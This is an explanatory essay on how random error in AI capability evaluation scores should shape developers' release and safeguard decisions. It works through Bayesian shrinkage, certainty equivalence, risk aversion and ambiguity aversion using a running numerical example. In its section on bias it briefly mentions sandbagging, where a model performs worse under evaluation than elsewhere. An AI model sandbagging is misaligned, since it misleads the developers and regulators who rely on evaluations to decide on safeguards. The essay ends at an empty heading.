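# How Measurement Noise in AI Capability Evaluations Affects Decisions Under Risk Aversion

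## What a noisy score tells a decision-maker

A capability evaluation is a test that estimates what an AI system can do, usually from its success rate on a set of tasks. The set is finite, so the score carries random error. A different set of tasks, or the same set on another day, would have produced a somewhat different score. Statisticians have well-established ways to measure and reduce this error, but it is less obvious how someone who must act on the score should treat the error that remains. If the error averages to zero over many repetitions of the test, they may be able to ignore it and take the score at face value. That may be true only if they are indifferent to risk, or the error may change some decisions even then.

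*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes capability evaluations as tests of how AI models perform on certain tasks. Some evaluations consist of multiple-choice questions that a short program can mark. Others set open-ended work, which a second language model often marks against a rubric. The headline figure that reaches decision-makers is usually an average over the items.

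*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a developer's decision as whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* reports that, after further evaluations, the company believes its model Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore requires stronger safeguards.

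Regulators and customers face different choices. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to mitigate a risk when an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and it may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A customer is usually comparing products. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a choice between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for an application that relies on coding and mathematics. Galleon scores 65.5% on a mathematics test and Dreadnought scores 63.0%, but Dreadnought scores higher on a coding test and a multilingual test. Whether Dreadnought is the better buy depends partly on how much of each gap is due to chance.

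### Noise and bias

All of these people want to know something they cannot observe directly. The US standards institute, in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", meaning its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. *True capability* is generalized accuracy in this sense: the score the system would get on an unlimited supply of tasks of the same kind. An observed score then breaks down as

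score = true capability + bias + noise

Noise is random error with a mean of zero. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, trace the idea to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century framework for human examinations. It treats a test score as a true score plus noise that is uncorrelated with the true score, so the average over repeated tests converges on the true score. Bias is error that pushes scores in one direction, and repeating or lengthening the test does not reduce it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* compares a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, which is consistent but wrong, with one that fluctuates at random, which is inconsistent.

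AI evaluation scores can be biased upward or downward. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a system trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones, and that poor prompting can hide real abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. It also describes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse under evaluation than in other contexts.

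Whether a disturbance counts as noise or bias depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. For example, Jo and Wilson model the score on an item as true performance, plus an effect of the question's phrasing, plus random error. If the evaluator rephrased every question for each run, the phrasing effects would average out and count as noise. But benchmarks normally keep one wording, and their writers tend to phrase all their questions in similar ways, so the effect stays in the score as bias however often anyone runs the test. In the worst cases Jo and Wilson found, it shifted the score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

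### Where the noise comes from

One source of noise is the choice of test tasks, since another equally good set would be a little harder or easier for the system being tested. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and points out that rerunning the test cannot reveal it, because the questions don't change. In Wang's example, a model can correctly answer half of all true-or-false questions of some kind. On a random set of 100 of them, it will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, even if its answer to each question never changes.

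The answers themselves also vary, since language models generate text by sampling. Wang's name for this is prediction noise. Miller shows how it combines with the draw of items. For a test of n independent items,

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

where the first term reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another, and the second how much its result on a single question varies between attempts. Asking each question several times and averaging shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. In Miller's worked case the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The between-item term is then 1/12 and the within-item term 1/6, so even unlimited resampling would remove only two thirds of the variance.

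Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that governs how random a model's word choices are, is an easier way to reduce noise, but it has drawbacks. At temperature zero the model outputs its most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this hides the variation without eliminating the model's underlying uncertainty. Some variation also remains, for instance from the way a provider batches requests. Miller shows that the change can also replace noise with bias. Consider true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between one third and 1, for an average of 67%. At temperature zero the model gets every question right on which its chance was above one half, and those make up 75% of the total. The score is steadier, but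 it no longer estimates the 67% average.

Grading adds noise when it requires judgement. Human markers disagree with one another, and a language model used as a judge may mark the same essay differently on different runs. If the model is consistently lenient, that is bias rather than noise, which is one reason to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error. When each item is answered once and marked right or wrong, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of items. Near a success rate of 50%, it is about 5 percentage points for 100 items and 10 for 25. Real tests can be noisier, for example when the items come in related groups.

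### A running example

Suppose a developer is concerned about one dangerous capability in a new system, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. The numbers here are illustrative. True capability is expressed as a success rate from 0 to 100 points. Before any test, the developer judges from earlier systems that the new system's true capability is probably around 40, with a standard deviation of 10. This distribution is the *prior*. The developer requires stronger safeguards or withholds release at 50, the *dangerous-capability threshold*. Under the prior, the system has about a 16% chance of exceeding that threshold.

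The developer can run a test of 100 items, with a standard error of about 5 points, or one of 25 items, with a standard error of about 10. Neither has any bias. The system scores 55. (Strictly, a 25-item test can't produce a 55, because its scores move in steps of four points. Treating the error as normal smooths that over, along with the slight dependence of the standard error on the success rate.)

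How far should the developer's opinion move? Write θ for true capability, m and τ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior, s for the score and σ for its standard error. Assume that the prior and the error both follow normal distributions. Bayes' rule makes the updated distribution, the *posterior*, proportional to the prior density multiplied by the density of the observed score given θ:

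exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(s − θ)²/2σ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal too. Its θ² term has the coefficient −½(1/τ² + 1/σ²). In a normal distribution with variance v that coefficient is −1/(2v), and so

posterior variance = 1/(1/τ² + 1/σ²) = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²)

The term in θ has the coefficient m/τ² + s/σ², which in a normal distribution equals the mean divided by v. Multiplying by the variance gives

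posterior mean = (σ²m + τ²s)/(τ² + σ²)

Both results become simpler with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²):

posterior mean = m + k(s − m)

posterior variance = kσ²

The quantity k, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight to give the score. The Stanford AIMS Lab defines a test's reliability in the same form, as the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between systems. In the example, m is 40 and τ² is 100, so the posterior mean is 40 + k(55 − 40).

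| | 100-item test | 25-item test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5 | 10 |
| Weight on the score, k | 100/125 = 0.8 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Posterior mean after a score of 55 | 52 | 47.5 |
| Posterior standard deviation | √20 ≈ 4.5 | √50 ≈ 7.1 |
| Chance that true capability exceeds 50 | 67% | 36% |

The same score from two unbiased tests puts the developer's best estimate on opposite sides of the threshold.

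A system with a true capability of 55 will average 55 over many unbiased tests, but a developer who sees a single score of 55 has to infer the capability that produced it. Systems at 50 and 60 are equally likely to score 55, since each score would have to be off by five points. But under the prior, a capability near 50 is about four and a half times as likely as one near 60. The true capability is therefore more likely to be below 55 than above it, with a chance of about 75% on the long test and 86% on the short one.

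Even when a score is unbiased, the best estimate of the underlying capability is therefore closer to the prior mean, because extreme scores are partly luck. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. It also raises low scores, so a 25 on the short test gives an estimate of 32.5. Taken at face value, the short test's score has a typical error of 10 points, which is no better than skipping the test and guessing 40. Combining the score with the prior reduces the typical error to about 7.

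These results depend on a sensible prior. If the developer had been much less sure beforehand, with a prior standard deviation of 20, even the short test would have had a weight of 0.8 and given a posterior mean of 52. A prior based on older systems may also be too low for a new generation, in which case shrinkage pulls the estimate below an accurate high score. The formula also assumes that scores centre on the true value, so it doesn't correct for bias. If weak prompting lowers the system's score by 5 points, the posterior mean is 2.5 points too low with the short test and 4 points too low with the long one, because the long test has more weight.

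### Risk aversion

Even the long test leaves the developer with a spread of possibilities around 52. How much that spread should matter may depend on the developer's attitude to risk. A *risk-averse* person prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists represent this preference with a concave utility function u, which converts each payoff into how much the person values it. Because u is concave, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

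A person with utility function u(x) = √x is offered a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The average payoff is $50. The expected utility is ½√100 + ½√0 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure $25. The toss's *certainty equivalent* is therefore $25, and this person would swap the toss for any larger certain sum. A *risk-neutral* person, whose utility function is a straight line, cares only about the average payoff and values the toss at $50.

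Measurement noise affects the developer's beliefs about a system, and through them the choice between releasing the system and restricting it. It doesn't change what the system can do: if its true capability is 48, then under the same release conditions it will be just as able to find flaws in software whether it scored 43 or 53 in the laboratory. The score is therefore not the payoff of a gamble, since nobody's welfare depends on it directly. Risk aversion applies to the consequences of the developer's choice, which are uncertain because the developer still doesn't know θ. Even the 25-item test reduces this uncertainty, by narrowing the standard deviation of the developer's beliefs from 10 points to about 7.

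## The case that unbiased noise can be ignored

In the running example, a score of 55 still leaves the developer with a spread of 4.5 or 7.1 points around the best estimate. Under some conditions, that spread does not affect the choice. The arguments for this come mostly from economics, where governments and central banks have long had to act on noisy measurements. Each argument relies on different assumptions about payoffs or how errors combine.

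### Linear payoffs

Suppose that the payoff from each available action is a straight-line function of true capability, c + dθ, with its own constants c and d for each action. The expected payoff after seeing the score s is then

E[c + dθ | s] = c + d × (posterior mean)

A risk-neutral decision-maker compares only expected payoffs, so two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same choice, whatever their variance.

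In the running example, suppose that releasing the system is worth $1 million × (50 − θ) more than restricting it. After a score of 55 on the 100-item test, the posterior mean is 52, so releasing would lose an expected $2 million relative to restricting. After the same score on the 25-item test, the mean is 47.5, so releasing would gain an expected $2.5 million. If the mean were 52 with a standard deviation of 10 rather than 4.5, the developer would still restrict.

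This justifies ignoring the spread of the posterior, but the developer still needs the standard error to calculate the posterior mean. A developer who took the score at face value would restrict the system after either test, and after the short one would give up the expected $2.5 million.

Evaluators can skip shrinkage when they compare two systems that have the same prior and took equally precise tests. Shrinkage pulls both scores toward the same point in the same proportion, so the higher scorer keeps the higher posterior mean. When the tests differ in length, shrinkage can reverse the ranking. With the prior from the running example, a system that scores 70 on 25 items has a posterior mean of 55, while one that scores 62 on 100 items has a posterior mean of 57.6.

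A straight line is often a fair approximation over a few points of capability, but not if those few points determine whether an attack works.

### Certainty equivalence

Many decisions are a matter of degree. Suppose the developer has to choose how strict the system's safeguards should be, on a scale where level a suits a system of capability a. Safeguards that are too weak leave some danger, and safeguards that are too strict waste useful work. If the loss is the square of the mismatch, its expected value is

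E[(a − θ)² | s] = (a − μ)² + v

where μ is the posterior mean and v the posterior variance. The best level is a = μ, because v adds the same loss whatever the developer chooses. After a score of 55, that means setting the safeguards at 52 with the long test and 47.5 with the short one. The unavoidable loss is 20 in the first case and 50 in the second. A developer who took the short test's score at face value and set the safeguards at 55 would face an expected loss of about 106.

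Economists call this result *certainty equivalence*, meaning that the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if the true value equalled the mean. (The certainty equivalent of a gamble is a different idea.) *Certainty equivalence*, a set of lecture notes, credits the term to Herbert Simon in 1956. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) considered a policy-maker who acts in sequence and needs a rule for how later actions will respond to new information. He showed that, under certain conditions, the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give the conditions as a quadratic objective and a linear law for how the situation changes from one period to the next. A planner can then solve the problem as if with perfect foresight and replace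 the unknown values with their best forecasts.

Certainty equivalence can hold even for someone who is averse to risk. Someone with a quadratic loss would rather have a certain mismatch of 5 points, for a loss of 25, than a coin toss between 0 and 10, for an average loss of 50. But the spread in θ raises their expected loss by the same amount under every action, so it doesn't affect which action they prefer. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, show the same for several instruments and targets. Additive noise in the outcomes raises the expected loss of every policy by the same constant, provided the noise is independent of the data the policy-maker uses.

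The relevant mean is again the posterior mean. *On Signal Extraction and Non-Certainty-Equivalence in Optimal Monetary Policy Rules* (Swanson, 2000) studies a central bank that can't observe the state of the economy and infers it from output and inflation. The bank's best interest rate depends only on its best estimate of that state. But if the bank writes the same rule in terms of the raw figures, the weight on each figure depends on how noisy it is. When the output figure becomes noisier, the bank should respond less to output and more to inflation. A developer with two tests of the same capability should likewise give less weight to the noisier one.

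Swanson also explains why people sometimes overlook this. If the truth equals the published estimate plus an error independent of that estimate, the estimate is already the best guess and the bank can use it unchanged. But the bank has to shrink the estimate first if it equals the truth plus an error independent of the truth. Benchmark scores are the second kind, because the noise comes from the test.

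With other loss functions, the mean can be a poor guide. In one example from *Certainty equivalence*, a quantity is nearly always −1 and very rarely a large positive number, with a mean of zero. Under the example's loss function, acting as if the quantity were zero gives an average loss almost three times that of the best action.

### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The safeguards example assumed that the developer knows what each level of safeguards will do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policy-maker who is unsure how strongly the economy will respond, and found that the best policy then differs significantly from the one under certainty.

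*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes Brainard's original model. A policy-maker has one instrument and wants to minimise the squared deviation of one variable from its target. If a is the setting of the instrument and y is the outcome, then

y = ba + ε

where b is the unknown effectiveness of the instrument and ε is a random disturbance. Let b have mean B and variance w, let ε have mean zero and be independent of b, and let the target be T. The expected loss is

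E[(T − y)²] = (T − Ba)² + wa² + variance of ε

The variance of ε is a constant and drops out, as certainty equivalence implies. But the term wa² grows with the size of the action, because a stronger push on a lever of uncertain strength makes the outcome more uncertain. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best action:

a = BT/(B² + w) = (T/B) × 1/(1 + w/B²)

The certainty-equivalent action is T/B. The best action is smaller whenever w is above zero, a reduction economists call *attenuation*. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace the rule to Fisher in 1962 and credit Brainard with popularising it in economics.

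Suppose a developer wants to lower the success rate that outside users can get from a system by 10 points. Each unit of a safeguard lowers it by 1 point on average, but the developer's uncertainty about that effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Under certainty equivalence, the developer would use 10 units. Brainard's formula gives 10/1.25 = 8 units, which lowers the expected squared miss from 25 to 20, leaving out ε. If the uncertainty comes from a noisy but unbiased evaluation of the safeguard, that noise has changed the best action.

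The result that uncertainty calls for weaker safeguards depends on the quadratic loss, which treats an overshoot and an undershoot of the same size as equally bad. If undershooting is much worse, the developer may need more than 10 units. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* also finds that some other forms of uncertainty about the economy's parameters call for more aggressive action. Swanson notes that the effect can go either way when more than one coefficient is uncertain, and that several simulation studies found it to be small.

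In other cases the effect is very large. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policy-maker with a target of 1 and an estimate X of the policy's effect, with standard error σ. A policy-maker who takes the estimate at face value chooses 1/X, which is enormous when X falls near zero. The expected loss from this rule is infinite for any nonzero true effect, however small σ is. When the true effect equals one standard error, the rule does worse than doing nothing 31% of the time. The action under the attenuated rule, X/(X² + σ²), is never larger than 1/(2σ).

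Even so, they would rather use an unbiased but noisy estimate in this rule than a precise one with moderate bias. The rule's worst-case loss is sensitive to bias but doesn't depend on the scale of the variance. Unbiased noise is tolerable in this setting because the rule adjusts for it.

### Pooling and spreading risk

Another argument is that errors cancel over many decisions. If an organisation makes N independent decisions and the payoff from each has a standard deviation of σ, the average payoff has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Over 100 decisions, the average varies a tenth as much as a single payoff. Even a risk-averse organisation can then judge each decision by its expected payoff, as long as no single decision is large relative to its resources.

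The noise still does harm. Suppose a company chooses between two models 100 times, for 100 different jobs. In each pair one model is better by 2.5 points, and each score has an independent standard error of 5. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of about 7, and the company will pick the worse model about 36% of the time. Errors in the scores go in both directions, but every wrong choice loses 2.5 points, so the losses add up. Over 100 choices the total loss is predictable, because the company can expect about 36 wrong choices, give or take five. If it had no prior reason to favour either model in a pair, it couldn't have done better with the same scores.

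Governments can also divide a single risk among many people. In a 1970 paper, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that the total cost of bearing a public investment's risk is insignificant when the public shares it, so the government should ignore uncertainty when it evaluates the investment. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes a passage in which they attribute this result to spreading each risk over many people and reject the explanation that governments can pool many diverse projects. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) associates the theorem with pooling.

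For a small risk, the amount a person would pay to avoid it is roughly proportional to its variance. If n people share a risk with variance σ² equally, each bears a variance of σ²/n². The amount each would pay is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n², and the total to 1/n. Suppose people with $50,000 each and the square-root utility function from the earlier coin toss share an even chance of gaining or losing $1 million. If there are 1,000 of them, each stands to gain or lose $1,000 and would pay about $5 to avoid the gamble, for a total of about $5,000. If there are a million, the total is about $5.

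According to Foldes and Rees in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), the theorem requires that the government collect all of a project's benefits, pay all its costs, and pass on the net result through taxes. The project's returns must also be independent of people's other income, and each person's share must shrink toward zero as the population grows. They conclude that these conditions hold only in extremely restricted circumstances, since many projects do well or badly along with the whole economy, and some gains and losses fall on small groups. Public goods also fail the condition about shrinking shares, because one person's benefit doesn't shrink when more people share the good.

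Gollier argues that most projects fail the independence condition. He estimates that using a single discount rate for all investments, regardless of how closely their returns follow the wider economy, reduces welfare as much as a permanent 15% to 45% fall in consumption would.

A widely deployed dangerous model could break all of these conditions. A serious attack might harm everyone at once, so that a larger population would not reduce each person's share of the harm. Or it might harm the patients of one hospital, who may never be compensated. And if a single loss bankrupts the developer, it will have no later decisions to average that loss over.

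The measurement errors may also be shared. For N errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between every pair,

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If N customers' errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error can't fall below ρσ², however large N is. If 100 customers each run their own independent test of a model with a standard error of 5 points, the average of their errors will typically be about half a point. If they all rely on one published score with the same standard error, ρ is 1 and the average will still typically be about 5 points.

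### Scores far from the boundary

Noise also doesn't affect the choice when the same action is best at every capability level the decision-maker considers possible. This is true however risk-averse the decision-maker is, as long as they prefer more to less.

In practice, there is usually a small probability that a system's true capability lies on the other side of the threshold. If the system in the running example had scored 20 on the 25-item test, the posterior mean would be 30 and the chance that its true capability exceeds 50 would be about 0.2%. With the same score on the 100-item test, that chance would be less than one in a hundred million. The developer can disregard 0.2% if a wrong release would do about as much harm as a wrong restriction, but not if it would do a thousand times as much. These probabilities depend on the normal distribution being accurate far from its centre and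 on any bias being small compared with the distance to the threshold.

### Routine choices

The position works best for everyday choices between models. If a company uses a model to summarise customer complaints, its benefit is roughly proportional to the share of complaints the model summarises well. A poor choice wastes a little staff time, and the company can change models next month. If the candidates were given the same test and the company had similar expectations of each, it can pick the one with the highest score and ignore the standard errors. If one candidate was given a much shorter test, the company should compare posterior means instead. If switching costs money, the company should switch only when the expected improvement covers that cost, and posterior means are enough to judge this too.

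## The case that risk aversion makes noise matter

When payoffs are linear, a risk-neutral developer can compare posterior means and ignore the spread around them. A risk-averse developer can't, because a noisy test leaves a wider range of possible consequences than a precise one, even when both give the same posterior mean. The extra noise can lead a risk-averse developer to restrict a system they would otherwise release, but it can also lead a risk-neutral developer to release one they would otherwise restrict.

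### More spread at the same average

If a utility function is concave, the average utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its average payoff (Jensen's inequality). This is why the person with square-root utility valued a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $25 rather than $50.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, extended this to comparisons between two gambles. They call Y riskier than X if Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z is noise that averages zero at every value of X. For example, if a second toss for $50 or $150 replaces the $100 prize in the coin toss, the average payoff is still $50, but the certainty equivalent falls from $25 to about $23.30. By Jensen's inequality, the average of u(X + Z) at any fixed X is at most u(X), so the overall average of u(X + Z) is at most the average of u(X).

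The paper proves that two other definitions apply to the same pairs of gambles. In the first, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y or is indifferent. In the second, a series of *mean-preserving spreads* turns X into Y, each moving probability from the centre of the distribution to its tails without changing the mean. The proof covers payoffs within a bounded range.

A gamble with higher variance is not always riskier in this sense. For example, a 90% chance of $50 (and otherwise nothing) has the same $45 average as a 90% chance of $35 and a 10% chance of $135. The second gamble has twice the standard deviation, $30 against $15, but the person with square-root utility values it at about $42 and the first at $40.50, because only the first can leave them with nothing. Variance can therefore be a poor measure of risk when the danger is a rare, very large loss.

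For the developer, whose payoff depends on true capability and not on the score, the relevant breakdown is

true capability = posterior mean + remaining error

where the remaining error averages zero at every score. Before the test, the variance of the developer's beliefs is 100. On average, the 100-item test turns 80 of this into movement of the posterior mean, which the developer sees before choosing, and leaves 20 as remaining error. The 25-item test splits it 50 and 50. The noisier test leaves the developer to choose with more of the original uncertainty unresolved.

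### Deriving the action line

Suppose releasing the system yields a payoff of c(T − θ), where T is the threshold and c is the gain or loss per point of capability. Restricting it yields a known payoff of zero. The developer's utility function is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures their risk aversion. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because a person with this function would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether they were rich or poor.

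After the test, θ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The payoff from releasing is then normal too, with mean c(T − μ) and variance c²v. For any normal payoff X with mean M and variance V,

E[−e^(−aX)] = −e^(−aM + a²V/2)

A sure payoff of M − aV/2 has exactly this utility, so the certainty equivalent of releasing is

c(T − μ) − ac²v/2

The developer releases the system if this is at least zero. Dividing by c and writing g for ac gives

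release if μ ≤ T − gv/2

The quantity g combines the developer's risk aversion with the size of the stakes. Suppose g is 0.4, c is $1 million and the posterior mean is 45, so the expected gain from releasing is $5 million. After the long test, with v = 20, the certainty equivalent is $1 million and the developer releases. After the short test, with v = 50, the certainty equivalent is minus $5 million and the developer restricts.

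The rule is easier to use in terms of the score s. With m for the prior mean, the posterior mean is m + k(s − m) and v is kσ², so the condition becomes

m + k(s − m) ≤ T − gkσ²/2

Dividing by k, and using 1/k = 1 + σ²/τ², gives the highest score at which the developer still releases:

action line = T + σ²[(T − m)/τ² − g/2]

The first term in the brackets comes from shrinkage. It raises the line when the prior mean is below the threshold, because a high score is then partly luck. The second term comes from risk aversion and lowers the line. Both effects grow in proportion to σ². In the running example, T is 50, m is 40 and τ² is 100, so the first term is 0.1.

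| Risk aversion × stakes, g | Choice with no test | Action line, 100 items | Action line, 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | Release | 52.5 | 60 |
| 0.2 | Indifferent | 50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | Restrict | 47.5 | 40 |

After a score of 55, the risk-neutral developer releases the system if the test was short and restricts it if the test was long. A developer with g = 0.4 who sees a score of 46 restricts the system after the short test and releases it after the long one, even though the short test gives the lower posterior mean, 43 against 44.8.

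The two developers move in opposite directions because noise pushes each of them toward what they would have done without a test. In that case the posterior is the prior, and the developer releases if m ≤ T − gτ²/2, which is equivalent to the bracketed term in the formula being at least zero. The risk-neutral developer would have released the system, so they need a very high score to change their mind, and a higher one if the test is noisier. The risk-averse developer would have restricted it, so they need an especially low score to release it, and a lower one if the test is noisier.

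Over many systems drawn from the same prior, the risk-neutral developer would release about 92% after the short test and 87% after the long one. The risk-averse developer would release none without a test, 50% after the short test and 75% after the long one. After a perfect test, both would release the same 84%, because restricting a system is the better choice for either developer exactly when its capability exceeds 50.

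At g = 0.2 the two terms cancel, and the line stays at 50 at any noise level. A moderately risk-averse developer can therefore compare the raw score with the threshold, which would be a mistake for a risk-neutral one. This result depends on the numbers in the example, but it shows that "risk aversion makes noise matter" is too simple, because noise already moves the risk-neutral developer's line from 52.5 on the long test to 60 on the short. Risk aversion shifts the line in the opposite direction by gσ²/2, which at g = 0.4 is 5 points on the long test and 20 on the short.

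### How much risk aversion this takes

With c at $1 million, a developer with g = 0.4 would pay about $195,000 to avoid a coin toss for plus or minus $1 million, and about $8.3 million to avoid one for plus or minus $10 million. Few large companies are that cautious about such sums. Economists often measure *relative* risk aversion, which is wealth multiplied by a. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) takes 2 as a plausible value. At that value, g is 2c divided by wealth, so g = 0.4 means that each point of capability changes the payoff by a fifth of the decision-maker's wealth. For a developer with $10 billion and c at $1 million, g is 0.0002, and risk aversion moves the line on the short test by a hundredth of a point.

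For such a company, risk aversion matters only if a wrong release could threaten the company itself. A developer might still want a much lower threshold because a wrong release does more harm than a wrong restriction, but a risk-neutral developer would have the same reason.

The direction of the shift also depends on restriction being the safe choice. If releasing instead has a known value and restricting has value c(θ − T), perhaps because hospitals need the system to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, the same calculation favors release when μ ≤ T + gv/2, so risk aversion raises the line. In practice, both choices usually have uncertain consequences, and a risk-averse developer has to compare how widely the outcomes of each could vary.

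Under some proposed rules, noise affects decisions regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers at least aim to identify "substantial" increases in risk over standard tools, such as internet searches, and defines substantial as greater than detectable. If a developer compares two systems at the conventional 95% standard, a difference has to be about 14 points to be detectable on the 100-item test and about 28 on the 25-item test. A developer who acted only on detectable increases would release more dangerous systems after a shorter test, however risk-averse they were.

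### How much safeguarding to buy

Risk aversion can also change how much a developer spends on safeguards. Suppose a developer expects misuse of a system to cost $10 million, and each point of capability changes that cost by $1 million. They can block a share x of the harm at a cost of $10 million × x². A risk-neutral developer would block half of it after either test. With a at 0.4 per million dollars, maximising the certainty equivalent gives

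x = (10 + 0.4v)/(20 + 0.4v)

which is 64% after the long test and 75% after the short one. The safeguard scales down the whole gamble, so it is worth more to a risk-averse developer when the gamble is wider.

Other precautions, such as holding a reserve, don't change the spread of possible costs. Suppose a company has $10 million this year, will have another $10 million next year, and expects to pay $4 million next year for an incident involving its model. If its utility each year is the logarithm of the money it has left, it will reserve $2 million, leaving $8 million in each year. If a noisy evaluation instead leaves the cost equally likely to be $1 million or $7 million, the company will reserve about $2.5 million. With a quadratic utility function, it would still reserve $2 million, even though that function is also risk-averse.

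At the best reserve, an extra dollar is worth as much this year as it is on average next year. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar rises faster and faster as wealth falls, so a spread in next year's wealth raises that average. With quadratic utility, the value rises at a constant rate, and the spread doesn't change the average. Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that risk aversion alone is therefore not enough to make people save more when their income becomes more uncertain. In 1990, Miles Kimball gave the name *prudence* to the additional property required, a positive third derivative of the utility function.

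Prudence can have the opposite effect on spending to prevent a loss. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-insurance, which reduces the severity of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. Consider a company with $100 million and a 55% chance of losing $80 million to an attack. A safeguard that lowers the chance to 45% saves an expected $8 million. At a price of $8 million, the safeguard changes neither the mean nor the variance of the company's final wealth, so a company with quadratic utility would pay up to that amount. A company with logarithmic utility would pay only about $5.1 million, because paying the full price would leave it with $12 million instead of $20 million after an attack, when it needs money most.

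*The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005) concludes from a model of this kind that prudence tends to reduce prevention. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) finds the opposite when the person pays for prevention in the period before the possible loss. If the company above with logarithmic utility could pay the year before from a separate budget of $56 million (the same as its expected wealth in the year of the risk), it would pay up to about $8.3 million. *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited* (Li and Dionne, 2010) shows that even when payment and loss fall in the same period, some prudent people spend more on prevention than a risk-neutral person would, as long as their prudence is below a certain level.

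Security work that a developer finishes before release is closer to Menegatti's case, while monitoring that costs money throughout deployment is closer to Eeckhoudt and Gollier's. A developer advised to respond to noise with "more caution" would still need to know which of these to spend more on.

### When the size of the noise is unknown

If the loss is a single event of fixed size, noise in the estimate of its probability makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose that, after an evaluation, the developer thinks the chance of an attack is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Expected utility is linear in the probability, so the developer should act exactly as they would with a known chance of 30%, however risk-averse they are.

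Many people would still prefer the known 30%, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys models for beliefs that a single prior cannot express. In the best-known of these, from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), a decision-maker judges each action by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions.

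Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule. The decision-maker calculates the expected utility of an action under each distribution, applies a function φ to each result, and then averages them according to how plausible each distribution is:

value of an action = average of φ(expected utility)

If φ is linear, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the decision-maker dislikes expected utility varying across the distributions. Because φ is separate from the utility function, someone can be ambiguity-averse without being risk-averse. Klibanoff and colleagues show that their rule approaches the 1989 rule as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity.

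For example, suppose a system scores 55, and the developer doesn't know whether the standard error is 5 or 10, because the test items may come in related groups. The developer is risk-neutral and c is $1 million. Releasing loses an expected $2 million if the standard error is 5 and gains an expected $2.5 million if it is 10. If the two are equally likely given the score, releasing gains $250,000 on average, so the developer releases. Under the 1989 rule, the developer restricts because the worst case is a loss. With φ(x) = −e^(−λx) and x in millions of dollars, the developer releases when λ is below about 0.1 and restricts when it is above.

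In this example, the worst case is that the test is precise, because that would make the high score more credible, so an ambiguity-averse developer can't just assume the largest plausible noise. The worst case also depends on which noise levels the developer includes. Adding a standard error of 1 to the set would lower it to a loss of about $4.9 million. Economists have also found it hard to extend these models to choices that unfold over time, which is a drawback for developers who run one test after another.

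### Fat tails

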